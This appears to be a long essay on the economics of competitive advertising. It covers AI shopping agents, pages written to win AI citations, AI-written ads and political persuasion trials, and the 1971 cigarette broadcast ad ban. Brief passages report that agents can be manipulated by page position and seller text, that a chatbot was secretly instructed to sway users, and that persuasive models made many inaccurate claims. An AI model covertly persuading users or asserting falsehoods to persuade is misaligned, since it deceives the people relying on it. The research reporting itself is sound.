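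Now a new seller offers the printer for $100 with fairly priced ink, and advertises how the others make their money. Buyers who learn about the overcharge buy the $70 printer and get their ink elsewhere, for a total of $80, rather than switch to the new seller. The new seller has paid to show customers how to get a better deal from its competitors, so no seller has a reason to run such advertising.

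Comparing rivals' advertisements doesn't help here because none of them mentions the overcharge for ink. Adding more sellers of the same kind wouldn't help either. The remedy has to come from a party that doesn't profit from the ink, such as a consumer magazine, a regulator or possibly the buyer's own AI agent.

An agent that easily finds cheap ink would save an inattentive buyer a lot of money. But when many buyers have agents, sellers earn less on ink and charge more for the printer. If 80% of buyers have an agent and the rest remain inattentive, sellers make an average of only $12 per buyer on ink, and the printer's price rises to $88. Buyers with agents pay $88, while the others pay $148, which is $18 more than before. If everyone has an agent, the printer costs $100 and the overcharge disappears. Agents can therefore make a market more honest, but until everyone has one, they can leave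 people without one worse off.

### Agents that shop for the buyer

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents are most likely to reduce sellers' excess profits in markets like this one, where sellers profit from buyers' mistakes. They also expect agents to compare far more offers than a person would and to resist advertising that contains no useful information, which would give sellers more reason to improve their products. In the contest formula, if agents ignore how often a shop advertises, the decisiveness of advertising falls to zero and the kettle shops have no reason to buy more.

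Shahidi and colleagues also point out that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare. This largely failed to happen, because sellers found ways to make their prices harder to compare. When products differ, easier searching can also raise prices, because buyers find products that suit them better and become less willing to switch. Agents may be better at seeing through complicated pricing, but sellers will adapt to them too.

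An agent also needs information about what its user wants. Someone selling a house can provide this easily, because they mainly have to weigh price against speed. It is much harder for a buyer, who may not realise how much they care about natural light until they have seen several dark houses. Even an honest, capable agent can recommend the wrong house if its instructions are incomplete.

How well an agent protects its user also depends on who runs it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent is easy to set up and can use the platform's own data, but it may favour products that earn the platform more, carry advertising, or leave out cheaper offers on other sites. A user's own agent can compare across sites, but platforms may slow it down or block it.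 If every platform steered its agent towards expensive products, switching platforms would not remove the bias.

Early experiments found that AI agents have weaknesses of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market where AI agents shopped among businesses represented by other AI agents. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025), agents chose products on a mock shopping site. A product's position on the page affected their choices, and small changes to its description could increase its sales. Both studies used 2025 models, and newer ones may choose better.

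Such habits in AI agents would give sellers something new to compete over. If agents tend to choose early offers, sellers will race to reply first without improving their products. Shared habits also matter more in agents than in people, because people respond to the same page in different ways. If millions of buyers use the same model, a page that the model ranks slightly higher could win nearly all of them. A small lead in effort might then decide the whole contest, so agents could increase its decisiveness instead of reducing it.

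Agents can overload sellers too. A person might ask three builders to quote for a new roof, while an agent can ask fifty with almost no effort from its user. Each builder then spends time on a quote that has a one in fifty chance of leading to work. Builders might respond by charging for quotes or by letting their own agents answer. An automatic estimate may be less reliable than one from a builder who has seen the roof.

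### Pages written for AI systems

Sellers and publishers already compete to be cited by AI systems that answer questions. Writing pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimization. Some of this work is useful to everyone, such as stating a product's size and price clearly, but some only moves citations from one page to another.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this competition. Each publisher chooses the content of its page. The AI system forms an answer by combining the pages closest to the user's question with what the model already knows. It then divides citations among the publishers, in most versions according to how close each page is to the answer. A publisher's payoff is

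share of citations − λ × distance of the page from its original version

where λ is the cost of moving away from what the publisher originally wanted to say.

The shares always add up to 1, so the publishers' combined payoff is 1 minus the total cost of rewriting. Rewriting can therefore only make them worse off as a group. But each publisher may take enough citations from the others to make its own rewriting worthwhile, so they can end up in the same trap as the kettle shops.

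Readers may still gain if the rewritten pages answer their questions better. The model measures this by how closely the answer matches the question and the cited pages match the answer. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a false page on the right subject can score as well as a true one. Whether this competition informs or misleads readers therefore depends on how well the AI system checks what it cites.

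Publishers may never stop rewriting their pages. Dekel and colleagues prove that when the system cites only the closest page, some versions of the game have no pure equilibrium. In those versions, some publisher always has a reason to edit its page again. A tiny edit can move all the citations from one publisher to another. Edits can also change the answer that publishers are trying to match, because the answer depends on the pages. When citations vary smoothly with closeness, the theory doesn't guarantee that the rewriting ends, but it usually does in simulations.

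Only a narrow family of the citation rules studied guarantees that publishers eventually stop rewriting their pages. But in some simulations, stable rules produced much lower total welfare for users and publishers than unstable ones. A platform that wants good answers may therefore have to accept that publishers keep rewriting their pages.

Some sellers will go further and write text meant to mislead agents. Agents can use the same defences as people, such as checking a seller's claims against independent sources and remembering which sellers were wrong before. An agent can do this with less time and effort than a person, but only if independent sources still exist and it can read them.

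### Who pays for the pages that agents read

Many independent sources live on advertising, and agents don't buy things because of advertisements they pass on the way. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models what happens when people send agents to read pages for them. If v is the value to an advertiser of one view by a person and a is the share of views that come from agents, the price of an advertisement is

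p = v(1 − a)

Suppose advertisers would pay $10 for a thousand human views. If agents account for 30% of views and advertisers can't tell which, they will pay only $7 per thousand. A site with a million views a month then earns $7,000 instead of $10,000. Hasan calls this an "attention lemons" problem, after the economist George Akerlof's account of used-car markets. In that account, buyers who can't recognise bad cars, or lemons, pay less for all cars.

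In this model, the site loses revenue because fewer people see its pages, not because advertisers can't tell agents from people, so the comparison with lemons is a little misleading. If advertisers could identify every human view, they would pay the full rate for the 700,000 human views and nothing for the rest, and the site would still earn $7,000. Better detection of agents would help sites with an unusually large share of human readers, but it would not restore the revenue of sites in general.

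People in the model use an agent whenever it saves them more trouble than it costs, without counting the revenue v that the publisher loses on each delegated visit. According to Hasan's theorem, they therefore delegate too much whenever v is positive. The proof supports a narrower claim, that delegation is excessive only if v is greater than m, because each delegated visit also earns the agent's provider a profit m. In that case, a fee of v − m per delegated visit would reduce delegation to the best level in the model.

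Even this claim depends on what the advertising was worth to society. In the model, all of v is a social gain. If the advertisements mainly moved customers from one kettle to an identical one, much of v was business stealing, and society loses less when nobody sees them. But the advertising revenue may also have paid for a journalist or a product tester, whose work would then need other funding.

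Publishers can respond by blocking agents or charging them. Hasan concludes that charging is always better for a publisher than blocking or doing nothing. This follows largely from the assumption that a toll, within limits, drives no agents away, because no other page is a good substitute. That may be true of a particular scientific paper, but it is less likely for a kettle review, which an agent can replace with one from another site. Hasan also assumes that a publisher can identify agents well enough to charge them, yet can't use the same ability to prove to advertisers that its other visitors are human.

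Shahidi and colleagues describe a feature from Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, that lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. These charges could keep independent reviewers in business, but they also make comparison more expensive. At 2 cents a page, an agent that reads 50 pages to choose a $25 kettle spends $1. To avoid that expense, it might skip independent reviews and rely on sellers' pages, which sellers have an incentive to keep free.

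## Trials of AI-made advertisements and political messages

The contest models depend on the assumption that an AI tool gives its first user an edge with real people. Advertisers and researchers have tested this on millions of people, and most trials find an edge. But nearly all of them measure what one user gains while rivals don't change their methods.

### An advertising tool trained on clicks

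Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations on their draft text, and they can run up to five versions. The tool's first model learned to imitate curated advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model, AdLlama, which was trained on what people clicked.

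The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, and trained a scoring model to predict which of the two drew more clicks. It was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used its scores as the reward for training the model that writes the text. After too much of this training, the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so they chose a version from before that point.

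The trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Meta randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest an improved imitation model. The click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

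Both groups had an AI tool, so the result shows the gain from using a better AI writer instead of a worse one. Both models were versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and current models might help their users more. Jiang and colleagues don't report purchases. They used clicks as a stand-in because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8) but no more advertisements. The number of times Facebook users saw their advertisements did not detectably change either, which fits the earlier point about platforms that control the number of slots.

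### Forty AI emails against ten human ones

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from another Meta system. People wrote 10 versions of a promotional email, and a language model turned these into 40 more. A predictor trained on the advertiser's past experiments ranked the model's first attempts, and the model used the ranking to improve them. The system then sent the 50 versions to 5.1 million recipients in three batches, using the better-performing versions more in later batches.

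Recipients opened the best AI version of the email 45.1% more often than the best human version. In two smaller trials, of a push notification and another email, the AI versions led by 46.7% and 36.2%, respectively.

This comparison favours the AI, which had four entries for every human one. If the AI and human emails had been equally good on average and equally varied, an AI email would still have come first 80% of the time, and AI emails would have taken the top six places, as they did here, about 24% of the time. At least 20 of the 40 AI emails did no better than the average human one. A 45% lead may be too large to be explained by the number of entries, but a fair test of writing quality would have given both sides the same number.

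Firms use the tool largely because it can write 40 versions cheaply, but they still have to test them. The version the predictor ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the eventual winner was ranked 19th. A firm therefore needs a record of past experiments and a large enough audience for new ones, and Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to smaller advertisers. If large firms gain most, the gap between rivals widens, which in the contest formula lowers total spending but takes customers from small firms.

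### Pictures, labels and stated preferences

Trials of AI-made pictures also show gains, as long as people don't notice the AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises the study *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*. Advertisements that AI made from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than ones made by human experts, while using AI to edit the experts' designs didn't significantly change clicks. Telling people that AI had made an advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%. If both figures applied to the same advertisement, a labelled AI advertisement would draw about 18% fewer clicks than a human one.

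*AI in disguise* covers more than 16 billion views of display advertisements from over 7,000 advertisers. AI-made images drew more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they did not look AI-made. The study was a quasi-experiment, in which circumstances rather than random assignment separate the groups, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the AdLlama trial.

Other systems are designed to predict which pictures will work before anyone sees them. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes a system that combines an image generator with models that predict performance and fit with the brand. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), the system's pictures beat both those made by human designers and those from an AI model optimized only for visual appeal. The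 live campaign was for a single outdoor activities company.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked people which of two advertisements they preferred. The 400 people who saw advertisements tailored to personality traits chose the AI version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. The 800 who saw general appeals, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity, chose it 59.1% of the time. AI did better with general appeals than with personality targeting, which is often presented as the special danger of AI advertising.

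### From clicks to money

All these advertising gains are in clicks, opens or stated preferences, not sales. A teasing headline can attract clicks from curious people who buy nothing, and an advertiser who pays per click still pays for those clicks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides some of the best evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give money. Participants chatted by text with either an AI model or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

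The experiment involved small sums and only one charity. Save the Children gained an extra 14 pence per person, but the experiment can't show whether some of that was business stealing, with donors who gave more later giving less to other causes.

### Why one adopter's gain doesn't predict everyone's

The same problem affects the AdLlama result. If better text makes people click on advertisements they would otherwise have ignored, then the clicks gained in the trial were new, and giving AdLlama to everyone would create more. But if people click on a fixed number of advertisements and better text only changes which ones, then each click an AdLlama user gained was one that another advertiser lost. The table shows click-through rates in both cases, assuming for simplicity that the trial's two groups compete only with each other.

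| | Before the trial | Without AdLlama, during the trial | With AdLlama, during the trial | Once everyone has AdLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better text creates clicks | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Better text moves clicks | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The trial's results are the same in both cases. In the second case, half of the measured gap is the control group's loss, and if everyone adopts AI, they all end up back where they started.

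The number of views held steady, so AdLlama users don't seem to have taken many views from the control group. But advertisers in both groups bid in the same auctions, and those with AdLlama might have won more views from people who click often and fewer from people who rarely click, with no change in the total. They might also have won clicks from advertisers outside the trial. If the 34,849 advertisers in the trial were a small share of Facebook's advertisers, most of the losses would fall on advertisers outside it. The control group would then be almost unaffected, and the trial would measure an adopter's gain correctly but miss the rivals' losses.

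Advertisers' own experiments can interfere with each other too. Suppose a kettle shop's advertisements raise purchases by 4 percentage points among people who don't see a rival's advertisements, and by 1 point among people who do. If the shop runs an experiment while the rival is showing advertisements to half the town for its own experiment, the shop measures an average gain of 2.5 points. When the rival finishes its experiment and advertises to everybody, the shop's gain falls to 1 point.

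Waisman, Sahni and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms*, studied this problem on JD.com, a large online retailer that also sells advertising, with an experimental design that accounts for what competitors are doing at the same time. They found that an advertiser who ignored competitors' actions could misjudge the effect of its advertising by a factor of two or more. Their experiments concerned advertising in general rather than AI tools, but a firm that tests an AI writing tool faces the same difficulty. Its test measures the tool's value against the current mix of rivals, some of whom have the tool and some of whom don't.

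A test run after every rival had adopted the tool would have the same problem. As in the adoption game described earlier, a firm that was the only one to give up the tool would lose heavily, so the test would still show a large benefit even if adoption had left nobody better off. To measure the equilibrium effect, a researcher would have to give the tool to all the competing sellers in some towns and to none in others, then compare total sales and profits.

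### How far a conversation moves political opinion

In politics, researchers have mostly tested conversations with AI models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

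The leading models of early 2025 shifted people's views by about 9 to 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that such conversations can also shift voting preferences.

Two results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a campaign would struggle to keep an advantage. First, they trained a scoring model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Second, tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a large database about voters would help little here. Rivals with modest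 budgets could therefore catch up, as they must if competing campaigns' efforts are to cancel out.

AI still has a clear lead over human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared newer models with several groups of people on 10 UK policy issues. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

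The AI's lead came from its speed. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate, but models were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. The most persuasive instruction told the model to provide facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation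 contained about one inaccurate claim.

The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This differs from the simulated Old Bailey trials, where misrepresentation and false information were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. With human audiences, inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

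If so, a campaign may lose less by being honest than the simulations suggest. Training models to imitate persuasive past conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by about 5 percentage points, with no significant change in persuasiveness. A campaign might therefore lose few votes by replacing its false claims with true ones, provided it had enough of them.

However, it would gain little from doing so. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Voters can't punish errors they don't notice, so policing them falls to AI developers, campaigns and rivals with time to check.

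### Fading effects and scarce conversations

A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's persuasive effect remained. In a follow-up five to ten months after the debater experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wants votes would therefore do best to reach people shortly before an election, when its rivals will be trying to reach the same people.

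Getting people to discuss a political subject may be harder than persuading them once they do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a trial in which 3,160 people used a chatbot in daily life. After four weeks, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, this had made little difference to their views because suitable conversations rarely arose. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which was highly effective.

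Paid participants will sit through a long political argument, but most voters have no reason to. If both campaigns have equally persuasive AI, they may compete mainly for voters' time. Campaigns would then naturally use the money saved on writing to make more attempts to contact voters, and the number of messages competing for voters' attention would matter more than the quality of the arguments.

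Voters' dislike of AI could discourage campaigns from using it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and the UK who saw AI as risky reacted especially badly to campaigns that used it, and were more inclined to avoid them in future. This hurts a campaign's reputation but does not necessarily weaken its arguments. Earlier research did not find that an AI label made political messages less persuasive, whereas the label on the AI-made pictures reduced advertisers' clicks by nearly a third.

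### When both sides have an AI advocate

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, each conversation had only one persuader. If two campaigns' AIs each moved the same voter 10 points on a policy, in opposite directions, the voter would end up in the same place, provided the effects simply add up. They may not, because people who disagree at the start move further. The most persuasive settings that Hackenburg and colleagues identified would shift opponents by an estimated 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for people in general. Part of the difference may arise because supporters have less room to move up the scale. Even so, two AI advocates might each win over mainly the other side's supporters, which would draw opinions towards the middle.

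*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants argued about voting by mail. Some defended their own view while an AI argued the opposite, and others argued against their own view with an AI partner. Opinions became less polarised in the first group than in the second, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and so did feelings about people on the other side. For those feelings, the comparison with a similar task without AI was inconclusive. Because participants supplied one side of the argument themselves, the result can't show what happens when two campaigns' AI systems compete for the same voter.

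A direct test would randomly assign people to hear an AI advocate for one side, for the other, for both or for neither. If the effects cancel out, people who heard both would end up with the same opinions as people who heard neither, despite the time they spent listening. In the most persuasive settings, two such conversations would together contain about 13 inaccurate claims, unless each advocate corrected the other's.

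## Experiments and advertising bans that measure rivals' losses

Most trials of AI-made advertisements don't show whether the customers gained were new to the market or taken from competitors, because that requires the competitors' data, which companies rarely share. Researchers have occasionally obtained such data through a search engine, a merger, a review website or government records. Nearly all of these studies predate generative AI and concern advertising in general, so they can test whether advertisers compete for a fixed number of customers, but they can't measure how many AI-made advertisements take from rivals.

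### Rivals on the same search page

When people search for a brand by name, its rivals can pay to appear on the results page too. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (Simonov and Hill, 2018) studies how many visitors these ads divert on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For its own business reasons, Bing shuffles the ads at the top of the page and varies their number in a small share of searches. The study covers 2017 searches for 1,459 popular brands that normally held the top ad position for their own names.

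In the later version of the paper, Simonov and Hill report that rivals take 1–2% of a brand's traffic when the brand's own ad is at the top. If Bing removes that ad, rivals take 6–15%, most of which goes to whichever rival moves into the top position.

These figures overstate the customers lost. After clicking a rival's link, 46% of people return to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 3.5–6% of those who click the brand's own link. Many of those who return presumably then go to the brand they originally wanted. Some may have mistaken the rival's link for the brand's and others may have been comparing sellers, but the two groups can't be separated in the data.

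Brands also pay to prevent rivals from stealing their visitors. According to earlier research cited in the 2018 draft, a brand that advertised on searches for its own name paid about 23 cents per click. But most of the people who clicked would have reached the site anyway through the free link below, so each additional visitor cost the brand between 60 cents and $1.03. As in the adoption game, much of this spending is a defensive payment to a supplier, in this case the search engine.

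In *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors*, Golden and Horton (2019) found no such stealing between two firms that considered themselves fierce competitors. Both ran online marketplaces for services, so similar that after the firms merged, one moved its customers to the other's website. Before the merger, one firm, called Firm Vary in the paper, had switched off its Google search advertising in randomly chosen parts of the United States. The merger gave the researchers both firms' data.

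Firm Vary got 23% fewer new signups where its advertisements were off. Its rival's advertisements moved to the top position on searches for Firm Vary's name but drew hardly any more clicks. The rival's signups rose by less than 1%, and the data rule out a gain of more than 6% with 95% confidence.

A 6% gain for the rival would equal about a quarter of Firm Vary's loss if the two firms were equally large, but more than three quarters if the rival were three times as large. A separate analysis of clicks gives firmer evidence on stealing, because Golden and Horton calculate that they would have detected even a partial transfer of Firm Vary's lost clicks to its rival.

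The experiment shows that two firms can bid on the same search terms, including each other's names, without taking many customers from each other. The two firms competed on only about 19% of the keywords for which the rival advertised. Golden and Horton conclude that some advertisers who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma may not be in one. The experiment doesn't show that Firm Vary's advertising expanded the market, because the missing customers may have gone to a third company, hired someone offline or bought nothing, and none of these would appear in the two firms' data.

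### Advertisements that help competitors

An advertisement for one restaurant can remind people that they would like to eat out, and they may then choose a different one. In an article for Stanford's business school, Lee (2016) describes 11 randomised experiments that Navdeep Sahni ran on an Indian restaurant review website in 2010 to measure this effect. The site had 189,650 users over the four months of data. Sahni controlled which advertisements they saw and recorded which restaurants' telephone numbers they looked up, which is closely related to placing an order.

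An advertisement raised such lookups for each competitor by 4% on average. Because a restaurant had many competitors, their combined gain was about five times the advertiser's. Highly rated restaurants with similar menus gained the most, up to 25%, while well-known ones gained nothing, probably because their customers needed no reminder.

This is nearly the opposite of the kettle shops' problem. If a restaurant receives only a sixth of the extra business its advertisement creates, it has reason to advertise too little, and a tool that made advertising cheaper could help all the restaurants. But Sahni found no sign of the benefit to competitors among people who saw an advertisement more than three times, while the advertiser's own sales rose with repetition. If restaurants used AI savings to repeat their advertisements, that benefit might therefore disappear. The extra restaurant orders may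 also have replaced home cooking or meals from places not on the website.

Advertising can also reduce total purchases. Moshary (2025), in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, studied an unnamed shopping website that stopped showing sponsored listings to 3% of its visitors. Sponsored listings took business from ordinary ones and reduced the total number of purchases. The website still profited from them because sellers paid it more for advertising than it lost in commissions. One likely reason for the lost purchases is that sponsored listings pushed down products that suited the shopper better.

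Other platforms' experiments were less discouraging. Columbia Business School describes an eight-day trial that varied the share of sponsored results between 16% and 26% for about 1.2 million users of Flipkart, a large Indian shopping website. The researchers concluded that such platforms could earn more from advertising without harming sellers or shoppers. But results varied by product, and sponsored electronics attracted fewer clicks and purchases than the ordinary listings they replaced.

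*Are consumers averse to sponsored messages?* (2024) reports an experiment on 3.3 million US users of a search engine. Making advertisements less prominent reduced both use of the search engine and traffic to newer websites. People seem to have learned from the advertisements about sites that the ordinary results missed. Advertisements may add less on a shopping website, because the website can rank products by what earlier shoppers bought.

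### Attacks on a named rival

Comparative advertising, which names a competitor and criticises its product, should be the most damaging kind to rivals. *Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) estimated the damage for over-the-counter painkillers in the United States, using data on more than 4,000 television advertisements shown between 2001 and 2005. The data recorded how much each advertisement cost and which brand it attacked.

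They had no randomised trial, so they inferred the damage from the brands' spending. If a brand spends sensibly, its last dollar of attack advertising must bring in a dollar. Money spent on attacks improved the attacker's own image about half as much as the same amount spent on self-praise, so roughly half of that return had to come from customers leaving the target. But many of those customers switch to a third brand or stop buying painkillers. Suppose the two brands are equally large and a quarter of the customers who leave the target go to the attacker. For the attacker to gain 50 cents from them, the target has to lose about $2.

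The actual estimates vary from pair to pair:

| One more dollar spent on | Effect on rivals' profits |
|---|---|
| Advil attacking Tylenol | Tylenol loses $2.00 |
| Tylenol attacking Bayer | Bayer loses $1.30 |
| Tylenol attacking Aleve | Advil, which nobody attacked, gains $0.10 |
| Aleve attacking Tylenol | Tylenol loses $2.00, Advil gains $0.33 |
| Tylenol praising itself | Each rival loses between $0.03 and $0.18 |

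Attacks were therefore worse than zero-sum for the sellers. When Aleve attacked Tylenol, the attack just paid for itself and Advil gained 33 cents, but Tylenol lost $2, so the three brands together were $1.67 worse off. Tylenol's self-promotional ads did its rivals far less harm. Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on comparative advertising, in which total advertising fell sharply, prices and market shares barely moved, and every brand's profit rose.

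These estimates assume that each brand spent the amount that maximized its profit. If the brands attacked each other out of habit or anger, the last dollar they spent may have brought back less than a dollar, and the estimates would overstate the damage. The estimates also leave out the value of what buyers learned from the ads. A patient with a sensitive stomach might be better off after hearing that a rival's pill irritates it, even if the rival loses sales.

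Cigarette makers faced the same conflict between profits and customers' knowledge in the 1950s, when brands competed by playing on smokers' health worries. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* found that this "fear advertising" lowered the companies' stock market value in 1953 and 1954. Their share prices recovered when it stopped, around when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued guidelines against such claims. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (Regulation, 1986) argues that the claims had informed smokers and pushed companies to improve their cigarettes quickly, and that the FTC had therefore ended a useful form of competition.

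### The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

From January 1971, US law banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio. Economists have often treated the ban as a test of whether cigarette advertising was a prisoner's dilemma. If the advertising only moved smokers between brands, a law that stopped all the companies at once should have raised their profits.

The companies behaved as though they expected this. Doron recounts in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* that in July 1969 the industry offered to leave television and radio by September 1970 if Congress exempted the agreement from antitrust law. The industry rejected the broadcasters' proposal for a gradual withdrawal over four years. A 1968 brokerage report had predicted that a ban would raise earnings per share by about 25% at one company and by more than 60% at others. A Philip Morris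 executive also said that television advertising was meant to get smokers to switch brands, not to create new smokers, but the company had an obvious reason to say so because it was accused of recruiting teenagers.

The companies reported the following figures to the FTC:

| | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio advertising | $217 million | $2 million | 0 |
| Other advertising | $97 million | $249 million | $307 million |
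| Total advertising | $315 million | $252 million | $307 million |
| Cigarettes sold | 534 billion | 547 billion | 595 billion |
| Cigarettes sold per adult | 3,969 | 3,982 | 4,110 |

In the first year, the companies saved $63 million, far less than their old broadcasting budget. For every dollar they cut from television and radio, they spent about 71 cents more on magazines, newspapers, billboards and other advertising. By 1974, their total advertising spending was nearly back to its 1970 level, although inflation meant that it bought about a quarter less. Doron's claim that spending stayed well below its earlier average for five years after 1971 is therefore wrong before adjusting for inflation.

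*The impact of advertising regulation on industry* also found that spending passed its old level within five years. In its model, industry dynamics (how the companies' advertising and competition developed over time) account for 74% of the recovery, and learning accounts for 26%. In the contest models, a cap on effort lets rivals keep their savings, but this ban capped only one kind of effort. The same problem would arise with a law that limited AI-written emails but not AI-written texts and telephone calls.

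Studies disagree about how the ban on cigarette TV advertising affected tobacco companies' profits. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) found that profits rose and competition between the companies weakened. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reached a similar conclusion about profits in a 1988 event study, a method that looks for unusual share price movements when news about a regulation arrives. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) also used an event study to examine the ban, but its results conflicted with those of an earlier study.

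An event study works best when news arrives suddenly, but investors could have begun to expect the ban after the brokerage report in 1968, the industry's offer in 1969 or the vote in Congress in 1970. Each event could also have changed their expectations about other anti-smoking laws, so a fall in share prices might reflect fear of those laws even if the ban itself was good for profits.

Researchers also disagree about how the ban affected competition. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban, which supports Eckard, but Bihari and Seldon (2006) found that the ban reduced the companies' market power. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) suggests why the answer might depend on the method. After the ban, buyers responded more to prices, which limits what a company can charge, but they also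 became more loyal to their usual brand, which protects that brand from rivals.

### Why profits and smoking might have risen anyway

Even a clear rise in profits would not prove that rival companies' cigarette advertisements had been cancelling each other out, because the ban also took the industry's most effective opponents off the air. From 1968 to 1970, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had to give free time to anti-smoking ones. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* gives the ratio as one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements, and Doron values the airtime at $50 million a year. This obligation ended when the cigarette advertisements did.

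Doron reports that cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year while the anti-smoking advertisements ran, then rose for several years after the ban. The companies may therefore have gained more from the loss of anti-smoking advertisements than from stopping their own. They also benefited because new companies found it harder to enter the market without television advertising, and because smokers were moving to low-tar cigarettes, which contained less tobacco and cost less to make.

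The rise in smoking does not prove that cigarette advertising never expanded the market, because anti-smoking advertisements were lost too. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) gives another reason for caution. Advertising can attract new buyers, but if it strengthens brand loyalty, it also lets companies charge more, which drives some buyers away. A ban removes both effects. If the second effect is stronger, prices fall and people buy more, even though the advertising did attract some buyers.

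In Motta's model, a ban that weakens brand loyalty usually lowers profits. Companies gain only if their products would differ strongly without advertising and the advertising brings in almost no new buyers. This may explain why tobacco companies in Europe lobbied hard against a ban even though US companies had offered to accept one. In a 1997 draft of the paper, Motta quotes a Philip Morris manager who expected that without image advertising, companies would compete for customers mainly on price.

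Saffer and Chaloupka, in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated from international data that comprehensive advertising bans can reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3%, but they expected a US ban on outdoor advertising alone to change little. Companies can avoid a partial ban by moving their spending to other media, so it is a poor test of advertising's effect on total sales. The comprehensive estimate suggests that the size of the cigarette market is mostly, but not entirely, fixed.

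Market expansion is not necessarily a benefit. If advertising increased cigarette sales by 6%, the companies' efforts did not fully cancel out, but smokers would probably have been better off if they had.

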